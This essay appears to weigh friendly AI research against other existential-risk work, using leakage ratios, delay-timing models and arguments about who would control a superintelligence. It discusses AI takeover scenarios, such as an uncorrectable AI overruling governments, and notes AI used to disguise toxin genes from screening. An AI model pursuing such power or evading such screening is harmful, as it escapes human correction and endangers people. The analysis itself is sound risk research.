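Gooen and Shovelain imagined two finish lines, one for the research needed to build any general AI and one for the research needed to build a friendly one. In their model, if the world reaches the general line first, the result is an unfriendly AI. Suppose that 200 units of general research and 2,000 units of friendly research remain. A project then helps only if it produces at least ten units of friendly research for each unit of general research. They called the amount of general research produced per unit of friendly research the leakage ratio. In this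 example, a project with a leakage ratio above 0.1 does net harm, even if it produces good safety research.

They then asked how fast a friendly AI project would have to work. Let f be the number of units of friendly research that remain for each unit of general research, l the project's leakage ratio, and E the general research that everybody else produces each year. If nobody else works on friendliness, the project must produce more than

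*f × E ÷ (1 − f × l)*

units of friendly research a year.

| Leakage ratio, with f = 10 | Friendly research needed, compared with everyone else's general research |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times |
| 0.05 | 20 times |
| 0.09 | 100 times |
| 0.1 or more | Impossible |

Gooen and Shovelain admitted that this requirement is depressing even without leakage. It depends on the guess that friendly AI needs ten times as much research. One commenter doubted this and suggested that a theory of friendliness might turn any sufficiently capable AI into a friendly one. Twenty good mathematicians might find such a theory in twenty years. But the resulting system might need more general ability than an unfriendly one, in which case its designers would have to develop dangerous knowledge in secret before they could use it safely. Gooen was very sceptical that such knowledge would stay secret.

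He also thought the model's most doubtful assumption was the sudden finish, in which whoever builds the first general AI determines the outcome. If people have years to study and correct early systems, as they have had so far, general research can sometimes help safety too. Researchers could not have found many of the faults in today's language models before the models existed.

Leakage is a real danger, however. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, which made chatbots better at following instructions and much easier to sell. Theorems about self-modifying agents have had no comparable commercial use, so their leakage has probably been low. Tools for finding proofs carry a greater risk, because a computer can check a formal proof automatically, which makes such proofs excellent material for training more capable AI. A funder could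 reduce this side effect by paying people to work out what a safety theorem should state, and leaving better proof-finding systems to the companies already building them.

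## Would a friendly superintelligence remove the other risks?

Cost-effectiveness estimates usually treat each danger separately. Supporters of friendly AI have long argued that this undervalues their work, because a friendly superintelligence could also prevent pandemics, wars and asteroid impacts. If they are right, much of the work on those dangers would only need to protect people until a friendly superintelligence exists.

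### The argument and its weakest step

Yudkowsky (2006) argued in a draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that AI could be "the powerful solution to other existential risks", and that people who underestimate intelligence might ignore their best hope of survival. Early humans had no impressive claws or teeth, yet they defeated lions and wolves by inventing new ways to fight.

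In the same chapter, Yudkowsky warned against assuming, when making this argument, that a superintelligence would do something just because it could. He called this mistake the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, because a superintelligence could make a cheesecake the size of a city but might not want to. He gave the example of people who say we should build powerful AI because it could invent medicines that save millions of lives, without considering whether it would choose to. The benefit therefore depends on first working out how to make the AI friendly.

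Yudkowsky and colleagues (2010) wrote that an AI smarter than humans could help people eradicate diseases and avert long-term nuclear risks. In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and Bostrom hoped that a friendly AI would do "enormous good" as well as avert catastrophe. Neither paper explains how an AI would keep two governments from fighting a nuclear war.

Muehlhauser had given a fuller version in a 2013 post for MIRI. He started from Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, which argued that what matters most is how the next millions, billions and trillions of years go. Muehlhauser thought that superintelligence was probably inevitable and that its values might override every other trend. In that case, our influence on the far future "must almost entirely pass through" our influence on superintelligence. He compared this to sending a probe to solar systems that will soon be out of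 reach forever. People on Earth can affect those systems only by changing what is in the probe.

Beckstead suggested setting out the argument in five steps, without necessarily endorsing it:

1. To a first approximation, only the future of humanity matters.
2. That future depends far more on how machine intelligence develops than on anything else.
3. There is therefore a very strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence develop in a better way.
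4. Friendly AI research is the most promising way to do this.
5. There is therefore a very strong presumption in favour of friendly AI research.

Muehlhauser called step 4 the "most dubious" and least explored part of the argument. He listed several alternatives, including AI strategy research, better technological forecasting and general improvements to science. MIRI's spending now reflects this doubt, since most of it goes towards stopping superintelligence rather than making it friendly.

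Step 2 needs a qualification too. Muehlhauser acknowledged in a note that a global catastrophe might halt scientific progress before anyone builds human-level AI. Preventing a nuclear war could determine whether anyone ever builds a friendly superintelligence, so step 3 can favour work on nuclear war as well.

### Does humanity have to solve the problem anyway?

Vladimir Nesov, who defended friendly AI research against multifoliaterose in 2010, argued that an intelligence explosion would certainly happen eventually unless civilisation ended first, and that its outcome would depend entirely on the values of the agents driving it. He thought that understanding the problem clearly could easily take 100 years and that almost nobody had started, so if the explosion was a century away, starting ten years late might be fatal. He added that people who ignored other dangers might survive them by luck,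 but that an AI would not come to share human values that way.

This is a good reason for somebody to start early, but it doesn't show that friendly AI should get the next dollar, because surviving the other dangers is just as necessary. Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of avoiding every other catastrophe until superintelligence arrives, and a 50 percent chance that superintelligence then turns out well. The overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 percent. Raising the AI figure by one percentage point adds 0.9 points to the total, compared with 0.5 for raising the other figure by the same amount. In this example, AI work is the better purchase only if a point of improvement there costs less than 1.8 times as much as a point of improvement in avoiding the other catastrophes.

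Nesov also assumes that nobody can enforce a permanent ban on superintelligence. If governments could, humanity might survive without ever building a friendly one, although the ban would have to last as long as people had computers.

### State risks and step risks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example. Without any means of deflection, an impact by 2030 is more likely than an impact by 2029. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as creating the first superintelligence. Delaying that transition doesn't automatically add to the danger, and may reduce it if researchers use the time well.

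Some dangers are a mixture. Inventing a cheap way to make a deadly virus is a step, but once thousands of people can use the method, the danger grows every year.

Bostrom judged the risks that build up while we wait (state risks) to be low compared with the one-time risk of the transition to AI (step risk). *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on the book, reports that a reader, Kenzi Amodei, disagreed, citing the "Great Filter", which is whatever explains why we see no alien civilisations. If most civilisations die out at about our stage, the risk of waiting may be much higher than it looks.

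### How long is it worth waiting?

Let r be the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from all the dangers that a friendly AI would remove. Let A(T) be the chance that superintelligence causes one if people build it after a delay of T years. Humanity survives both with probability

*(1 − r)ᵀ × (1 − A(T))*

Waiting one more year reduces the first part by a fraction r. Waiting is worthwhile only if safety work that year increases the second part by a larger fraction, which happens when A falls by more than about r × (1 − A).

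If the yearly risk from everything except AI (r) is 0.1 percent and the risk from AI (A) is 10 percent, a year's delay breaks even when it lowers AI risk by 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.09 percentage points. A year's delay would be justified if it reduced AI risk from 10 to 9.8 percent, but not if it reduced it only to 9.95 percent. Ord's estimates for everything except AI total roughly 8 or 9 percent a century, which is close to 0.1 percent a year.

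This calculation makes several strong assumptions:

- A friendly AI ends all the other risks immediately and permanently.
- Somebody can enforce the delay.
- The other risks stay constant and don't affect AI risk, although a war could make governments more careless with AI.
- Only survival counts, so the formula ignores people who die of ordinary causes during the delay.

AI risk also may not fall during a delay. If chips keep getting cheaper while companies are barred from building more powerful AI, many more groups will be able to build a superintelligence when the delay ends.

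In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by one percentage point. McAleese estimated that state risks such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change add only about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year. If these were the only other dangers, waiting a thousand years would add a risk of only about 3 percent.

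New technologies make waiting more dangerous. Again using Ord's figures, McAleese put the risk from engineered diseases and other inventions at about 8 percent this century, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. A friendly superintelligence could protect people from those inventions, so if superintelligence came first, humanity's chance of survival would be 90 percent. If it came last, the chance would be 0.92 × 0.9, or 83 percent. But coming last would leave more time for safety work, and would be safer if that work cut AI risk from 10 percent to below about 2 percent. McAleese therefore preferred to slow down all the dangerous technologies, including AI, while speeding up protective ones.

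A steady fall of one percentage point a year is probably too optimistic, since researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Damon Binder assumed that safety work removes the same share k of the remaining AI risk every year. The yearly fall is then k × A. Setting this equal to r × (1 − A) shows that people should stop waiting when AI risk reaches

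*A = r ÷ (r + k)*

In Binder's example, r is 0.1 percent and k is 10 percent. The table adds other values and shows how long the wait would be if AI risk started at 50 percent.

| Yearly risk from other dangers | Share of AI risk removed each year | AI risk at which to stop waiting | Length of wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% | 62 years |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 39 years |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 17 years |
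| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 118 years |
| 1% | 2% | 33% | 20 years |

With Binder's values, waiting 39 years raises the chance of survival from 50 percent to about 95 percent. In the last row, safety work is slow and the other dangers are large, so AI risk is still one in three after the best wait of 20 years, and the other dangers during that time bring the total chance of disaster to about 45 percent.

Binder also noticed that governments may have different reasons for haste. A government that fears destruction in a war faces a higher yearly risk than humanity as a whole. If its risk is 1 percent a year, it should be willing to launch a superintelligence once AI risk falls to 9 percent, while humanity should wait until it falls to 1 percent. Partial progress on safety could therefore make the world more dangerous. If researchers published a technique that reduced AI risk from 15 percent to 8 percent,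 the government might launch at once, exposing everyone to an 8 percent risk that they would otherwise have avoided for years.

### Saving people who are alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counted only people alive now and so favored much less delay. He compared humanity to a heart patient considering a risky operation. The operation may kill the patient, but the untreated disease will, and waiting for a better surgeon is also dangerous.

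In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Launching it immediately increases life expectancy if

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk would be as high as one in three.

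Bostrom's figures also raise the break-even point for waiting, because the ordinary death rate of about 2.5 percent a year largely replaces r. With an AI risk of 10 percent, safety work would have to lower that risk by about 2.2 percentage points a year to justify waiting, compared with 0.09 in the earlier calculation. McAleese and Bostrom therefore disagree mainly about whose deaths to count, and much less about how dangerous AI is.

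In many versions of Bostrom's model, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before launching it, because he expected safety to improve fastest once researchers could study the finished system. Researchers would use tests during the pause to decide when to launch, and would wait longer if the system kept failing. He warned that a badly planned pause could push the work into secret or military projects, or require a powerful system of control that outlasts the danger.

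Most of the benefit in Bostrom's model comes from curing old age, which is not a goal of work on asteroids or nuclear war. The model is therefore little help in judging which work best prevents extinction. Medicine might also slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledged that if people became confident of a 90 percent drop in the rate of age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer AI. He did not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

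Bostrom, replying to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, wrote that he would not argue that it is correct to count only existing people, or endorse doing so all things considered. He had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside. His 2003 work suggests that such an analysis could give a very different answer, because even very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay makes their existence more likely. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

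### Could another disaster come first?

A friendly AI cannot prevent a catastrophe that happens before it exists. In *Other Existential Risks*, multifoliaterose argued that human-level AI might be so far away that people would have to deal with the other dangers without it. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.1 percent, the chance that one happens before human-level AI arrives is about 5 percent if AI takes 50 years, but only 1 percent if it takes ten. In 2023 the median researcher at MIRI expected human-level AI within nine years, so this objection looks weaker than it did in 2010.

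But even if superintelligence is near, friendly superintelligence may not be. Suppose companies could build an unfriendly one in ten years, but a friendly one needs 50 years of research. Humanity would then have to hold back AI for 40 extra years, while the other dangers continued. The halt that MIRI now wants would also prolong exposure to those dangers. Over the full 50 years, the risk of another catastrophe would be the same 5 percent, and halving the yearly risk from pandemics, war and everything else would reduce it to about 2.5 percent.

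People who expect a long halt should therefore value work on other risks more highly. McAleese likewise argued that reducing those risks would let humanity delay AI more safely if alignment took longer than expected. A donor who supports MIRI's campaign has a reason to support pandemic defences too, because those defences would protect people during a halt.

Even disasters that leave most people alive can increase AI risk, for instance by making it harder for countries to agree on safety rules. In his discussion with Nesov, multifoliaterose suggested that the best way to make the first superhuman AI friendly might be to promote stable relations between countries, so that no government builds one in desperation.

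### Would the danger stay low?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anything people do now could keep existential risk very low for a very long time. Harris, who summarised Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*, describes a simple model in which every century has the same value and the same chance q of ending in extinction. Counting only the centuries that humanity survives, the future is then worth

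*(1 − q) ÷ q*

centuries on average. If people remove this century's risk completely but leave later centuries as dangerous as before, the value rises to 1 ÷ q. The gain is always exactly one century. With a risk of 20 percent per century, the future goes from being worth four centuries to being worth five. With a risk of 1 percent, it goes from 99 to 100.

Preventing a single war or asteroid impact has this limited effect. A friendly AI is supposed to reduce the danger in every later century as well. If it permanently cut the risk from 20 percent to 1 percent per century, the future would be worth 99 centuries instead of four. The argument about the far future therefore seems to favour friendly AI strongly over other ways of preventing extinction, but it depends on the improvement being permanent.

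A risk of 1 percent per century would still be far too high for the immense future Muehlhauser had in mind. At that rate, humanity would have less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 100,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an average risk below about one in 14,000 per century.

Thorstad examined three reasons to expect lasting safety after a dangerous period: humanity may become wiser, grow rich enough to pay for protection, or spread to other planets. He found none of them convincing. Spreading to other planets, for instance, would probably not help much against a hostile AI, which could follow people there.

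Thorstad thought the best case was a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which societies accept more danger while they are poor and spend more on safety as they grow richer. But he objected that the worst dangers probably come from new technology, not from consumption as the model assumes, and that more spending on safety might not be enough. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) found that faster technological progress may reduce total risk, because it shortens the time spent at each dangerous level and lets people afford more safety sooner. This can fail if government policy is bad enough or if the acceleration itself causes danger, and critics of the race to build AI fear both.

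Thorstad mentioned advanced AI only in a footnote. One reader of Harris's summary complained that AI is the main reason most people expect lasting safety. Another replied that nobody has shown that a godlike friendly AI would fix everything forever. The complaint is fair, since a friendly superintelligence might watch for new dangers and stop them early. But to keep the risk low for a million years, its goals would have to survive an enormous number of changes to its own code, and no hostile rival could ever overtake it. The argument about the far future therefore depends on the most demanding kind of friendly AI, the kind Yudkowsky wanted proofs for.

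Supporters don't have to think permanent safety is likely. Suppose a friendly AI has a 10 percent chance of reducing the risk to 0.1 percent per century, and otherwise leaves it at 20 percent. The future would be worth about 104 centuries on average, 26 times as much as without the AI. This answers Thorstad if the 10 percent is reasonable, but nobody has evidence for that figure, so Karnofsky's worry about Pascal's Mugging applies. Donors who care only about people alive today can ignore this dispute.

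### Who would control it?

Companies and governments mostly aim for AI that does what its designers or users intend. Such an AI may not reduce the other risks. A superintelligence that obeyed a government at war might design new weapons for it, and the danger of a nuclear exchange or an engineered disease could rise even though the AI worked as planned. The argument that a friendly superintelligence would remove the other risks applies only to an AI that acts for the benefit of people in general, or one whose users want that too.

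Even a friendly AI would need very different amounts of power to deal with different dangers.

| Danger | What the AI would have to do | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Find and deflect the remaining large ones | Telescopes and spacecraft |
| New diseases | Detect outbreaks and design vaccines quickly | Laboratories, factories and governments that cooperate |
| Nuclear war | Persuade governments to disarm, or disarm them | Great influence over armed states, or control of them |
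| Hostile AI | Stop anyone from building one | Constant monitoring of computers worldwide |

An AI would need the least power to stop asteroids, but astronomers have already found nearly all the large ones. It could protect people completely from war and hostile AI only if it could overrule governments. If a few people controlled the AI, Wei Dai's objection to giving them such power would apply. If the AI answered to nobody, any mistake in its goals could be impossible to correct.

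In 2026, Bostrom described a gentler role for a superintelligence, which could advise leaders on the likely consequences of their decisions, help countries coordinate to avoid war, and counter new bioweapons. This would probably reduce the danger a good deal, though leaders could still ignore the advice.

MIRI's 2017 plan for a deliberately limited AI would have left out much of this wider protection, since the AI wouldn't necessarily cure diseases or settle conflicts. Donors therefore cannot assume such an AI would bring all the benefits of an unlimited one.

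### What weaker AI already does

Weaker AI systems may provide some of this protection before superintelligence arrives. If they help to prevent pandemics and secure important computers, they lower r, which makes it safer to delay anything more powerful. But they could also make attacks easier, which would raise r and strengthen the case for haste. Bostrom expected that if death rates changed suddenly around the arrival of human-level AI, they would rise. Such systems might help people make bioweapons, control swarms of drones or start a war, while new medicines would still need long trials.

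AI could make software more or less secure, because an AI that is good at finding flaws in programs helps both the people who repair those programs and the people who attack them. Finding a flaw helps defenders only if they can repair it everywhere before attackers use it, and power stations and hospitals often take a long time to update their software.

The best experiment so far on whether AI helps novices do biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is better evidence than a written test, because laboratory work depends on practical skills that a chatbot may not be able to teach. The result somewhat eases the fear that AI already lets almost anyone make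 a dangerous virus.

The trial doesn't rule out a moderate effect, though, and it tested novices using models from mid-2025. Trained biologists, who already have the practical skills, might gain more from an AI's knowledge, as did the researchers who used AI to disguise toxin genes from screening software. Repeating the trial with the latest models, and with experienced scientists as well as novices, would show more directly whether AI is raising the risk of engineered disease.
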